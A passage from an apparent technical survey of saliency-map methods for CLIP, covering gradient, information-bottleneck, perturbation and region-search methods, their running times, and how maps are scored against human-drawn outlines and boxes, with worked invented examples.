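This gradient is the inner sum in Grad-ECLIP. Within a single-head layer, GAME multiplies it by the attention weight, Grad-ECLIP multiplies it by a rescaled substitute for that weight, and LeGrad uses a similar gradient without a weight. Cui and Fan argue that the gradient shows where more attention would raise the score, while the attention weight shows where attention went. If so, Grad-ECLIP, which flattens the attention, would mostly show where the network should attend, which would explain how such a poor network produces such convincing maps. The argument applies even more strongly to LeGrad, although LeGrad does not alter the network.

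They raise a separate objection to the rescaling. In their description of the algorithm, Grad-ECLIP first divides every query and key by its length, a step that the published formula omits. For a query of (1, 0) and keys of (0.8, 0.6) and (1.414, 1.414), the products are 0.8 and 1.414, so the second patch gets more attention. After the division they are 0.8 and about 0.71, and the first patch gets more. (Cui and Fan print 8.60 for the first patch's final weight, which a rescaling to between 0 and 1 cannot produce, but the reversal is real.)

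Their demand that a map look poor when the network performs poorly is less persuasive, because even a low score for "a dog" can depend mainly on the dog in the image. They also disclose an interest in the matter, because reviewers of their other papers kept asking for comparisons with Grad-ECLIP.

Deletion tests give some evidence that a map computed from an altered network can still carry information about the original. When Cui and Fan repeated that test, accuracy on the intact images was 71 per cent, far higher than the altered network achieves, so they must have tested the original CLIP. Removing the 10 per cent of pixels that Grad-ECLIP ranked highest cut accuracy to about 52 per cent. The ranking therefore carries information about CLIP, but the derivation does not guarantee this, because the gradient comes from the altered network.

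Later variants move further from the original calculation. Imran and Lee (2025), in *Multi-Modal Interpretability for Enhanced Localization in Vision-Language Models*, add a module, MMEL, that transforms the patch queries, compares them with one another and weights the results by layer. To process the patches at what they call three scales, MMEL multiplies the vectors by 1, 0.75 and 0.5, which doesn't change the area of the image that each vector covers. They searched for the settings that scored best on measures of explanation quality, so good scores on the same measures are weaker evidence than they would be for an untuned method.

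*Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç et al., 2026) changes the prompt's vector before computing a map, to keep the map from spreading to regions that match the prompt only because related concepts have similar vectors. However, the map then explains the altered vector's score, much as CLIP Surgery's maps explain an adjusted score.

### M2IB: adding noise to the features

Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, find important features by replacing as many as possible with noise while the image still matches the text. Their method, M2IB, inserts a filter after one layer of the image encoder:

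Z = λ ⊙ f + σ(1 − λ) ⊙ ε

The features f are the layer's normal output, ε is random noise and σ sets its strength. Each feature has its own λ between 0 and 1, unrelated to the λᵢ of Grad-ECLIP. Where λ is 1, the feature passes unchanged, and where it is 0, only noise gets through. The rest of the encoder turns Z into an image vector in the usual way. M2IB then adjusts λ to make the following quantity as large as possible:

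cosine(image vector from Z, text vector) − β × information kept

The second term is an upper bound on how much information about the image passes the filter. A feature passes only if it raises the cosine by more than the penalty for keeping it, and the map shows where features passed. CLIP's parameters stay fixed, but the method searches for λ from scratch for each image-text pair, taking ten steps on ten copies of the pair.

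M2IB therefore measures something different from a gradient. The surviving features are enough for a good match, but the original score may not have depended on all of them, and it may have depended on others too. If the dog's head and body are each enough to match "a dog", the filter may keep only the head, even though CLIP used both. Wang and colleagues note that M2IB sometimes highlights only part of an object, such as a bridge, and suggest that CLIP relied on a few patterns in those cases. The penalty for keeping information could produce the same result.

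The map depends on β, a setting that has no counterpart in CLIP. A smaller β enlarges the highlighted area. The filter lets nearly everything through when β is very small and discards nearly everything when β is very large. The noise strength and the choice of layer also affect the map. If the filter is placed too early, it blocks features before the network has built anything informative from them, and if it is placed too late, it has little effect.

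Wang and colleagues tried 27 combinations of the three settings on 500 web images with captions. They judged each combination by removing the highest-ranked regions, retraining CLIP on what was left and measuring the relative increase in its error. A larger increase means that the map had found more of the useful content. In layer 9 alone, the increase ranged from 5.63 to 12.72 per cent depending on β and σ. The same combination worked best for both the web images and chest X-rays, but the best settings for their captions differed. Zhao and colleagues consider this dependence on settings an obstacle to practical use. Wang and colleagues acknowledge it and advise choosing the settings based on several measures, example maps and the purpose of the explanation.

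*TIB* (2026) removes one of the choices by learning the noise strength separately for each image and caption. It still fixes β at 0.1 and, like M2IB, uses the ninth layer. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) is another attempt to develop the approach.

### Maps for single words

Most of these methods can also run on the text encoder to show which words of the prompt mattered for its match with the image. CLIP's text encoder is also a transformer, and its end-of-sentence token has the same role as the image encoder's class token. Grad-ECLIP applies the same formula to the text encoder, but adds up the maps of the last eight layers because this gave the best test results for text. For a photo with the caption "A dog is playing with frisbee", it gives "dog" and "frisbee" the highest values. M2IB places a second filter in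 the text encoder that keeps the parts of the caption that match the image vector. Both methods assign values to tokens, which may be pieces of words.

The doubt about single heads also applies to these text maps. When Cui and Fan changed the last eight layers of the text encoder to a single head, accuracy fell from 55.90 to 31.29 per cent, a smaller loss than on the image side.

For a paragraph-long prompt, a text map shows which words mattered for the whole image but doesn't connect them to regions. One way to connect them is to make a separate image map for each word. Zhao and colleagues did this with Grad-ECLIP and found that the map for "holding" highlighted a person's hands, while the map for "standing" highlighted the legs and some sticks in the snow. On 60 photos, they also compared the maps of two-word phrases with combinations of the single-word maps. The sum of the two single-word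 maps was very close to the phrase's map, with an average cosine similarity of 0.975 for matching adjective-noun pairs.

They take this as a property of CLIP, but part of it follows from the formula. For a fixed image, the prompt affects Grad-ECLIP only through the gradient, which changes in proportion to the text vector. If the vector of "green toy" is close to the sum of the vectors of "green" and "toy", its map must also be close to the sum of their maps, apart from the effects of the ReLU and any rescaling. The experiment may therefore show more about how the text encoder combines words than about how CLIP finds them in an image.

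Khan and Lee (2026), in *What does CLIP see per token?*, connect words and regions without gradients. Their method, TCLIP, compares patches with the text as the plain map does, but computes a separate cosine for each word in the prompt, using that word's own final vector. It repeats this for 25 slightly shifted versions of the image, realigns the maps and averages them after discarding extreme values. It then uses a statistical threshold to identify the background, which it sets to the lowest value in the map. Every word gets its own map, including words like "with", whose map in one example highlights the space between a woman and her pets.

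CLIP's matching score uses none of the vectors that TCLIP compares, although Khan and Lee describe these cosines as a breakdown of that score. The vector for "with" also contains information from other words in the prompt, so its map may reflect those words too. Khan and Lee don't explain why their maps avoid the bright backgrounds that Li and colleagues found in plain maps. They acknowledge that TCLIP initially treats all words as equally important, and they plan to weight the words by the text encoder's attention.

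## Masking the image and rerunning the model: methods and running times

A perturbation method masks part of the image, runs CLIP again and records the new matching score. It leaves the model unchanged, whereas gradient methods trace the score back through the network, and some alter the calculation to do so. Each recorded score is therefore CLIP's actual output for an image, which makes the maps easier to interpret, although few of CLIP's training images had pieces missing. The main drawback is time, since each mask requires another forward pass.

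### Occlusion

The table of masked regions for the beach photo was an example of occlusion, the simplest perturbation method. The value of region i is the drop in the score when that region is masked:

Hᵢ = S(x) − S(x without region i)

Here x is the image and S is its matching score with the prompt. The drops in that table are therefore the values of the map. Masking four regions one at a time takes five forward passes, one for the intact photo and one for each mask.

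Occlusion on a real photo requires choosing which regions to mask, since the photo isn't already divided into a dog, a frisbee, sand and sky. An early form of occlusion, by Zeiler and Fergus, moves a square of fixed size across the image and records the output at each position. Masking the patches in ViT-B/16's 14 by 14 grid one at a time takes 197 passes, including one for the unmasked image, while centring the square on every pixel of a 224 by 224 image takes 50,177.

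Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2022), in *Believe the HiPe*, point out that nobody knows the size of the important features in advance, so the user may have to repeat the procedure with squares of several sizes. A small square may leave enough of the dog visible for a good match wherever it is placed, and a large one may cover both the dog and the frisbee.

Occlusion also misses evidence that occurs twice. If a photo shows two dogs and either is enough to match "a dog", masking one of them barely changes the score. Both dogs then look unimportant, even though masking them together would lower the score a lot.

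### RISE: averaging over random masks

RISE masks many places at once. It fills a coarse grid with random zeros and ones, enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and multiplies the two, which darkens the image wherever the mask is close to zero. After doing this with N masks, it gives each pixel u the value:

H(u) = (1 / Np) Σₖ S(x ⊙ Mₖ) · Mₖ(u)

Mₖ(u) is the value of mask k at pixel u, and p is the average value of a mask. The result is roughly the average score of the masked images in which the pixel stayed visible.

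Suppose each mask keeps two of the four regions of the beach photo. There are six such masks, with these invented scores for "a dog":

| Regions kept | Matching score |
|---|---|
| Dog and frisbee | 0.27 |
| Dog and sand | 0.28 |
| Dog and sky | 0.25 |
| Frisbee and sand | 0.22 |
| Frisbee and sky | 0.19 |
| Sand and sky | 0.20 |

The three images that keep the dog have an average score of 0.267. The averages for the sand, frisbee and sky are 0.233, 0.227 and 0.213, so RISE ranks the regions in the same order as occlusion. But if RISE had drawn only three of the masks (dog and sky, frisbee and sand, and sand and sky), the sky would average 0.225 and come second, ahead of the frisbee at 0.22 and the sand at 0.21, only because it appeared alongside the dog. RISE needs many masks to average out such coincidences.

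CLIP's scores make this harder, because even a poor match has a cosine well above zero. The formula divides by the number of times a pixel should stay visible, rather than the number of times it did. With 8,000 masks that each keep about half the image, a pixel should stay visible about 4,000 times, but the actual count typically differs by about 45, or 1.1 per cent. At an average score of 0.23, this difference shifts the pixel's value by about 0.0026, and a region with a smaller effect can't be distinguished from the noise. Dividing by the actual count would remove this error, but not the error from regions that happen to appear together.

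RISE always needs a fairly large number of masks (8,000 for a ResNet-50 classifier), which Cooper and colleagues attribute to uneven coverage. Larger images need more masks, while a coarser grid needs fewer but produces a coarser map. The user can't know beforehand how many masks will be enough.

A tutorial from OpenVINO, a toolkit for running trained networks efficiently, applies a similar idea to CLIP, using random crops instead of masks. It scores each crop against the prompt, subtracts the score of the whole image and adds the difference to every pixel in the crop. The tutorial uses 300 crops for a quick map and 2,000 for a smoother one.

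CLIP resizes each crop to the model's full input size, so a crop of the dog's face becomes a close-up. The crop's score measures how well that close-up matches "a dog", not how much the face contributed to the whole photo's score. The tutorial also adds up the differences without dividing by the number of crops that covered each pixel, so pixels near the centre, which lie in more crops, tend to get larger values, positive or negative.

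### ScoreCAM: the network's own channels as masks

ScoreCAM replaces the random masks with masks made by the network. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet produces a coarse picture for each channel, and ScoreCAM uses each of these pictures as a mask:

H = Σⱼ wⱼAⱼ, with wⱼ = softmax(S(x ⊙ Aⱼ↑))

Aⱼ is the picture from channel j, and the arrow means that ScoreCAM enlarges it to the size of the image. The softmax runs over all channels. If one channel responds to fur, multiplying the photo by that channel's picture leaves mainly the dog visible. CLIP then scores the masked photo, and a high score gives the channel a large weight in the final map. Grad-CAM combines the same pictures but computes the weights from gradients.

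Because of the softmax, the channel weights depend on the scale of the scores. If the masked images for two channels have cosines of 0.30 and 0.28, the first channel gets only 2 per cent more weight than the second. Multiplying the cosines by CLIP's scale factor of 100 before the softmax gives the first channel more than seven times the weight of the second.

ScoreCAM's weights come from a softmax, so none are negative. Each channel therefore brightens the map wherever it is active, even if the image masked with it matches the prompt badly. Chen and colleagues found that about 47 per cent of Grad-CAM's weights for CLIP were negative. They also found that ScoreCAM's maps were noisier than Grad-CAM's, measuring noise by how much neighbouring values in a map differ.

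### The cost of a forward pass

Each of these methods takes roughly the time of one forward pass multiplied by the number of masks. Chen and colleagues published timings in 2022 that can be used to check this. They ran CLIP's RN50x16 on one Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card and averaged over 200 samples. gScoreCAM is their shortened version of ScoreCAM. The last column of the table below is the total time divided by the number of forward passes.

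| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Seconds per map | Milliseconds per forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 8,001 | 0 | 166.57 | 21 |
| ScoreCAM | 3,073 | 0 | 55.75 | 18 |
| gScoreCAM | 301 | 1 | 7.40 | 25 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 210 |

RISE used 8,000 masks and ScoreCAM used 3,072, one for each channel, and both needed one extra pass. The first three methods took between 18 and 25 milliseconds per pass, although their total times differ by a factor of more than 20. Group-CAM, a related method, made 96 passes in 1.99 seconds, which is also 21 milliseconds per pass.

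The rule does not hold for Grad-CAM, whose time includes a backward pass and overheads that would be negligible next to thousands of passes. Other methods with one forward and one backward pass took up to 0.82 seconds, four times as long as Grad-CAM. Overheads also affect gScoreCAM, which makes about a tenth as many passes as ScoreCAM but was only seven and a half times as fast. A fixed overhead of about two seconds would account for the difference, but the initial forward and backward pass can explain only a small part of it, since Grad-CAM finished in 0.21 seconds.

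The time per pass also depends on the network. On the smaller ViT-B/32, gScoreCAM took 0.84 seconds to make the same 301 forward passes, or less than 3 milliseconds each.

A RISE map takes almost three minutes, which may be acceptable for a single photo. At that rate, the 10,000 photos of ImageNet-V2 would take 19 days on the same card. ScoreCAM would take six and a half days, gScoreCAM 21 hours and Grad-CAM 35 minutes.

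### Newer timings and the case of CLIP Surgery

Zhao and colleagues published another set of timings in 2025, for ViT-B/16 on an Nvidia RTX 3090. They measured the average time from giving CLIP the image and text to obtaining the map.

| Method | Seconds per map |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.0114 |
| Raw attention | 0.0117 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.0117 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.0165 |
| GAME | 0.0228 |
| Rollout | 0.0298 |
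| M2IB | 0.5781 |
| CLIP Surgery | 2.9423 |
| RISE | 6.2376 |

Grad-ECLIP takes only slightly longer than methods without gradients because its backward pass stops at an upper layer instead of continuing to the pixels. M2IB is 35 times slower than Grad-ECLIP because it optimises its filter for each image-text pair. RISE is about 380 times slower than Grad-ECLIP.

Running times can safely be compared only within a table, so these figures can't be combined with those of 2022. Combining them would make RISE, at 6.24 seconds, look faster than gScoreCAM, at 7.40 seconds, although RISE took more than 22 times as long when both ran on the same card and network. The two comparisons used different cards and backbones, and perhaps different numbers of masks. If RISE processed its masks one at a time at the speed of the raw attention method, it could process only about 530 in 6.24 seconds. With 8,000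 masks, each would have taken 0.8 milliseconds, which would require running many of them together.

CLIP Surgery took 2.94 seconds, which is surprisingly long for a method that makes one forward pass and needs no gradients. Its second path repeats the attention of the last six blocks without their feed-forward layers, so the image encoder should do less than twice its normal work. Yet CLIP Surgery took 250 times as long as the raw attention method. When Zhao and colleagues discuss the timings, they explain why RISE is slow but not why CLIP Surgery is.

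One possible cause is the text encoder. CLIP Surgery subtracts what a prompt has in common with the other prompts in a list, so it needs a vector for each prompt. With 50 class names and 80 templates per name, the text encoder would have to process 4,000 texts. If the timing included this kind of work, 2.94 seconds would be a poor measure of how long the map itself takes, because the text vectors don't depend on the image and the user could compute them once for a whole collection. The published comparison doesn't confirm this explanation, though, and the delay could also come from an inefficient implementation.

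Zhao and colleagues show RISE maps and report the method's running time, but they left perturbation methods out of their measurements of map quality, partly because these methods need so much computation. At 6.24 seconds per map, making a RISE map for each of the 50,000 ImageNet photos in their tests would have taken about three and a half days on their graphics card, compared with 14 minutes for Grad-ECLIP. These times don't include testing the maps.

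### Running masks together

The simplest way to save time is to process many masked images in one batch on a graphics card, which keeps the number of masks the same. This works for occlusion, RISE and ScoreCAM because none of their masks depends on the result of another. Once the card is fully occupied, the time again grows with the number of masks.

OpenVINO's tutorial uses a queue that prepares new crops while the network is working on earlier ones. It also encodes the prompt once and runs only the image encoder for each crop.

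CLIP encodes images and text separately, and RISE's masks don't depend on the prompt, so the vectors of its 8,000 masked images can be reused for every prompt on the same photo. Each new prompt takes one run of the text encoder and 8,000 cosines. ScoreCAM can reuse its masked images in the same way, because its channels don't depend on the prompt either. A gradient method has to repeat at least its backward pass for each prompt. The gap in running time between the methods is therefore smaller for hundreds of prompts on one photo than for a single map.

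### gScoreCAM: keeping the channels with the largest gradients

gScoreCAM saves passes by using only some of ScoreCAM's channels. Chen and colleagues developed it for RN50x16, where it works as follows:

1. Run the image and the prompt through CLIP once to obtain the 3,072 channel pictures.
2. Run one backward pass to obtain the gradient of the matching score for each channel, averaged over all positions.
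3. Keep the 300 channels with the largest average gradients and discard the rest.
4. Use those 300 pictures as masks and score the 300 masked images.
5. Add up the pictures, weighted by their scores as in ScoreCAM.

The gradients only select the channels, and the weights still come from actual scores. The number of selected channels is fixed, so larger networks don't need more passes. ScoreCAM would need more than 4,000 passes on RN50x64, which has 4,096 channels in this layer.

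Chen and colleagues chose the number of channels, k, by drawing a box around the brightest area of each map and comparing it with an annotated box. The table shows the resulting accuracy in per cent. The two columns use different scoring rules, so only figures within a column are comparable.

| Channels used | COCO | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.72 | 49.83 |
| 100 | 19.25 | 54.97 |
| 200 | 20.50 | 53.75 |
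| 300 | 20.83 | 56.61 |
| 500 | 20.89 | 57.38 |
| 600 | 20.89 | 56.55 |
| 300 chosen at random | 18.55 | 55.12 |
| All 3,072 (ScoreCAM) | 20.43 | 57.78 |

On COCO, a collection of photos that often contain several objects, accuracy hardly changes beyond 300 channels. The method uses 300 because 500 did about as well but took longer.

In the row for random channels, the method keeps most of ScoreCAM's accuracy with only 300 channels, so many of the 3,072 channels must be redundant for this purpose and can be skipped to save time. Choosing the channels by gradient instead adds 2.3 points on COCO and 1.5 on ImageNet-V2. The ImageNet-V2 gain is less certain because the figures there rise and fall by about a point as k grows.

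This test measures only localisation. Discarding channels produced cleaner maps, more concentrated on the object, but the discarded channels may have shown context that CLIP used. In the beach photo, a channel for sand might have a small gradient for "a dog" and be discarded, even though masking the sand lowers the score by 0.03.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that gScoreCAM is much slower than methods that need only one forward pass and that it doesn't work well on transformers.

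### Hierarchical Perturbation: from coarse to fine

Hierarchical Perturbation (HiPe), by Cooper and colleagues, needs fewer passes through the model because it starts with a coarse round and then examines closely only the parts of the image that mattered in it. It uses only the model's output, so it can run on any backbone.

HiPe begins with a coarse grid, about 8 by 8 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. It takes blocks of two by two cells that overlap by half, replaces each block in turn with its average colour and runs the model. If the score drops, HiPe adds the drop to the map over that block. If the score rises, it adds nothing. It then doubles the number of cells along each side and repeats the procedure, but only for blocks where the map reaches this threshold:

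threshold = min + (max − min) / 2

The minimum and maximum come from the map computed so far. HiPe stops when no block reaches the threshold or when the blocks are only a few pixels wide.

An 8 by 8 grid contains 49 such blocks, a 16 by 16 grid 225 and a 32 by 32 grid 961. If a small object accounts for most of the score, HiPe skips most of the finer blocks. The threshold depends on the highest value in the map, so a single strong region raises it and quickly eliminates weaker ones. A threshold at the average would keep more of them. If the evidence is spread evenly over the image, many blocks pass the threshold and HiPe skips far fewer.

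Cooper and colleagues report that HiPe is more than 20 times faster than existing black-box methods, with maps of similar or better quality. They tested it on photos from COCO and PASCAL VOC, checking whether the map's brightest point fell on the named object and how the model's output changed when they removed or restored the highlighted areas. The number of passes depends on the image and the model, so the 20-fold speedup may not hold for CLIP.

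The threshold can also distort the map. Suppose the first round on the beach photo gives the drops from the occlusion example: 0.08 for the dog, 0.03 for the sand, 0.02 for the frisbee and 0 for the sky. The threshold is 0.04, so only the dog goes on to the next round. The sand keeps its 0.03 as a coarse blur. Every later round adds further drops to the dog's score, so the dog looks more dominant in the final map than it did after the first round.

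HiPe can almost completely miss evidence that is spread over several regions. In a photo with two dogs, masking either one might lower the score by only 0.005, because the other dog remains. If masking the sand lowers it by 0.03, the threshold is 0.015, so HiPe examines the sand in detail and skips both dogs. Occlusion at any single scale would make the same mistake, but in HiPe the mistake is permanent because later rounds never return to a block that failed the threshold. RISE is less prone to this because some of its random masks hide both dogs at once.

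### Better starting points for a region search

Another family of methods searches for the set of regions that best supports the model's answer. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each image into about 64 pieces by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour. A greedy search starts with all the pieces hidden and reveals the one that gives the highest score by itself. It then tries adding each remaining piece, keeps the best, and repeats this until it has ranked them all. The score is usually the probability of a class, not the matching score of a single prompt.

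Ranking 64 pieces this way takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 trials. Gu and colleagues count about 4,112 runs of the model per image for CLIP ViT-L/14. The search can also test a candidate by removing it from the full image. Running the model twice per trial, once with the candidate added and once with it removed, would account for most of the difference.

A greedy search can begin badly because it considers one piece at a time. Suppose the dog's head and body each score 0.12 alone and 0.25 together, while the frisbee scores 0.14. The search reveals the frisbee first, even though the head and body make the best pair. Gu and colleagues propose two ways to find a better starting set.

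CoPAIR merges the 64 pieces into 16 larger groups. It scores each group alone, keeps the best 14 and scores all 91 pairs of these, which takes 107 runs in total. The best group or pair, occasionally with one more group added, becomes the starting set.

TRACE searches directly for the best set of a fixed number of pieces, normally eight. In each round, it draws 32 random sets of eight, keeps the seven with the highest scores and makes the pieces in those sets more likely to appear in the next round. After five rounds, it has scored 160 of the roughly 4.4 billion possible sets, and it returns the best of those 160.

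With either method, the greedy search then orders the pieces in the starting set and ranks the rest. Gu and colleagues tested this on 100 photos that ViT-L/14 had classified correctly. The insertion score in the table is the average class probability as the pieces reappear in ranked order (higher is better), and the deletion score is the average as they disappear in that order (lower is better).

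| Starting set | Runs of the model | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,112 | 0.839 | 0.108 |
| Eight random pieces (three trials) | 3,691–3,742 | 0.825–0.827 | 0.129–0.143 |
| CoPAIR | 3,653 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| TRACE | 3,733 | 0.872 | 0.120 |

TRACE reduces the number of runs by only 9 per cent, about as much as a random starting set does. The benefit of choosing the set carefully is a higher insertion score. Part of that improvement follows from how TRACE chooses the set, because it searches for sets that give a high score when everything else is hidden, which is close to what the insertion score measures. The deletion score gets slightly worse with both CoPAIR and TRACE.

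The savings are larger with PhaseWin, a search that doesn't rescore every remaining piece after each step. On CLIP's RN101, PhaseWin alone needed about 1,790 runs, compared with 4,080 for the greedy search, but its insertion score was 0.569 instead of 0.668. Starting PhaseWin from CoPAIR's set raised its insertion score to 0.669, matching the greedy search with about 1,670 runs, or about 40 per cent as many.

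A user who needs only the eight most important pieces can stop after TRACE's 160 runs, but the selection depends heavily on the number requested. Gu and colleagues compared the top four pieces from a search for eight with the result of a search for four, and on average only 43 per cent of the pieces were the same. The pieces in either set are therefore not simply the most important ones in order.

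The search time depends on how many runs can be batched together as well as on the total number of runs. TRACE can score the 32 sets of a round in one batch. The greedy search can batch the trials within a step, but it must choose a piece before it can begin the next step.

### Interactions between patches and words

The methods described so far give each region one number. Methods that use more masks and also remove words from the prompt can measure which regions and words interact.

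Take the prompt "dog catching frisbee" and the invented scores below, for the beach photo with and without the dog.

| | Prompt with "dog" | Prompt without "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo with the dog | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Photo without the dog | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The dog in the photo raises the score by 0.09 when the prompt contains the word "dog" and by 0.01 when it doesn't. The difference, 0.08, is the interaction between the dog's region and the word "dog". The interaction between the frisbee's region and the same word might be close to zero, because the frisbee raises the score by about the same amount with or without that word.

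These scores leave the rest of the photo and the prompt intact. The weighted Banzhaf interaction instead averages over many combinations of visible patches and words. With i for a patch, j for a word and T for a random selection of the other patches and words:

I(i, j) = average over T of [S(T with i and j) − S(T with i) − S(T with j) + S(T)]

Each of the other patches and words enters T independently with a fixed probability. A probability of 0.5 hides half of them on average, and a higher one keeps the combinations closer to the original photo and prompt.

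*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) builds FIxLIP on this quantity. The method covers interactions between patches and words, between patches, and between words. In the paper's tests on COCO and ImageNet, explanations that included interactions did better than maps that score each part separately.

ViT-B/16 divides an image into 196 patches, so a ten-word prompt gives 1,960 patch-word pairs, and the image alone gives another 19,110 pairs of patches. No one can try every combination of visible patches and words, so a method has to estimate the interactions within these pairs from a sample of them.

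CLIP encodes images and text separately, which keeps the computation for such a sample manageable. Encoding 1,000 masked images and 64 shortened prompts takes 1,064 encoder runs, and comparing every image vector with every text vector then gives 64,000 scores. A model that processes image and text together would need 64,000 runs. Each masked image appears in 64 of the scores, so the scores are not independent, and the number of image masks still limits how accurately the method can estimate interactions between patches. Even so, the user can find out which words a bright region belongs to with about a third of the passes that ScoreCAM makes on RN50x16.

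## Testing maps against human annotations

Researchers most often compare saliency maps by checking them against annotations, which are outlines or boxes that people have drawn around objects. Large collections of annotated photos already exist, and the check needs no further runs of CLIP once the maps are ready. It measures localisation, or how well a map picks out the annotated object, so highlighting the sand in the beach photo doesn't raise a map's score, even if CLIP's matching score depended heavily on the sand.

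### Scoring a map against an outline

An outline divides the pixels of a photo into object and background. Zhao and colleagues compared maps with outlines in five ways:

- The pointing game counts a hit if the brightest point of the map lies on the object. The score is the share of photos with a hit.
- The energy-based pointing game adds up all the values in the map and takes the share that lies on the object.
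- Pixel accuracy divides the map into bright and dark pixels at some cut-off. It is normally the share of all pixels that are bright on the object or dark on the background.
- Mask IoU is the IoU of the bright area and the outlined object.
- Average precision (AP) uses every possible cut-off. At each one, precision is the share of the bright area that lies on the object, and recall is the share of the object that is bright. AP averages the precision as recall rises from 0 to 1.

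These measures can rank two maps differently. Suppose the beach photo consists of 100 equal cells and the dog fills 20 of them. Map A gives a value of 1 to five cells on the dog's head and 0 to everything else. Map B gives 0.8 to the whole dog and to nine cells of sand, and 1 to one more cell of sand. With a cut-off of 0.5, the scores are:

| | Pointing game | Energy-based | Pixel accuracy | Mask IoU | AP |
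|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | Hit | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Map B | Miss | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The pointing games favour a small bright spot in the right place, while the other measures favour a map that covers the whole object. Pixel accuracy is also easy to inflate. A completely dark map would score 0.80 here, because all 80 background cells would count as correct.

### Scoring a map against a box

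Boxes are quicker to draw than outlines, so many image collections are annotated only with boxes. To compare a map with a box, researchers choose a cut-off, find the largest connected area above it and draw the tightest box around that area. They then calculate the IoU of this box and the annotated one.

Suppose both boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and one lies 50 pixels to the right of the other. They share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so the IoU is 0.33. This is a hit if the test requires an IoU of at least 0.3 and a miss if it requires 0.5.

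Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, define the resulting score as:

BoxAcc(τ, δ) = share of photos where IoU(box from the map, annotated box) ≥ δ

Here τ is the cut-off and δ the required IoU. If a photo has several annotated boxes for the class, matching any one of them is enough. MaxBoxAcc is the BoxAcc at the best cut-off for the whole collection. MaxBoxAccV2 averages this over three levels of strictness:

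MaxBoxAccV2 = ⅓ Σ max over τ of BoxAcc(τ, δ), for δ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7

The second version also considers every bright area instead of only the largest, since the object may be small.

### Choosing the cut-off

Some researchers set the cut-off with Otsu's method, which uses only the values in the map. Each possible cut-off splits the pixels into two groups. The method multiplies the two groups' shares of the pixels by each other and by the squared difference between the groups' average values, then picks the cut-off with the largest product.

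Suppose 60 per cent of a map is background with a value of 0.1, 20 per cent is a dog's body at 0.3 and 20 per cent is its head at 0.9. Separating the head from the rest gives a between-class variance of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.75² = 0.09, while separating the whole dog from the background gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.06. Otsu's method picks the split with the higher variance, so the box goes around the head. If the cut-off is instead chosen to best fit the annotated boxes, it might be 0.2, which would put the box around the whole dog.

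Choe and colleagues studied methods that learn to find objects from photos labelled only with a class, and objected to how earlier researchers had chosen the cut-offs. Many used a fixed value, usually 0.2, although the best value depends on the photos and the network. Others tuned their settings on the annotated test photos, which gave the methods information they were supposed to do without.

The journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), adds that papers rescaled their maps differently before applying the cut-off. Some divided by the largest value, and others subtracted the smallest value first. The difference would matter for a map of CLIP's cosines. If the cosines run from 0.18 to 0.26, dividing by the largest leaves every pixel at 0.69 or above, so a cut-off of 0.2 selects the entire photo. Subtracting the smallest first would make the same cut-off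 exclude every pixel with a cosine below 0.196.

To compare the methods fairly, Choe and colleagues tuned each one on the same number of annotated photos, tested it on separate photos, and scored it at its own best cut-off. Five newer methods then showed no major improvement over class activation mapping (CAM), the 2016 predecessor of Grad-CAM. Earlier papers had reported that scores on ImageNet rose from 43.6 to 48.7 per cent, in a test that also required the model to predict the correct class.

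Finding each method's best cut-off requires the annotated boxes of the test photos. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) argues that scoring at this cut-off therefore overestimates performance, while automatic choices such as Otsu's method underestimate it. The best cut-off is still reasonable for comparing methods, but the score should not be taken as what a user without boxes would get.

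### gScoreCAM and a blob in the middle

Chen and colleagues tested gScoreCAM with both kinds of cut-off. On COCO they used Otsu's method and required an IoU of 0.5, and on ImageNet-V2 they searched for the best cut-off and reported MaxBoxAccV2. They used only the class name as the prompt. Their results, in per cent, are from 2022 and predate CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and Grad-ECLIP.

| Method | Backbone | COCO | ImageNet-V2 |
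|---|---|---|---|
| gScoreCAM | RN50x16 | 20.83 | 56.61 |
| ScoreCAM | RN50x16 | 20.43 | 57.78 |
| Group-CAM | RN50x16 | 13.06 | 50.85 |
| GAME | ViT-B/32 | 12.82 | 47.79 |
| gScoreCAM | ViT-B/32 | 12.73 | 45.26 |
| Grad-CAM | RN50x16 | 11.59 | 38.90 |
| RISE | RN50x16 | 7.26 | 41.39 |

gScoreCAM and ScoreCAM were about equally accurate and clearly ahead of the rest on COCO, but even they missed about four boxes in five. RISE has the lowest COCO score in the table despite its 8,000 masks. Of all the methods tested, only xGradCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did worse, with 5.60. The order also depends on the network. With the smaller RN50x4, gScoreCAM rose to 22.17 per cent on COCO, while Group-CAM fell from 13.06 to 1.29. (The paper also tests maps for parts of objects, but it swaps the values of two methods between tables, so those results are best ignored.)

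Chen and colleagues grouped the COCO photos by number of classes to find out where gScoreCAM had an advantage. Every method's IoU fell as the number of classes grew, but gScoreCAM's fell least. In photos with at least four classes, its median IoU was about 0.03 higher than ScoreCAM's and 0.07 to 0.10 higher than Grad-CAM's and GAME's. ScoreCAM did better on objects that filled more than two thirds of the photo, because its bright areas tend to be large.

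The scores on ImageNet-V2 look much better, but most of its photos show one object near the middle. Choe and colleagues therefore included a baseline that ignores the photo and always returns the same blob, brightest at the centre. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) gives the formula for one version:

value = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

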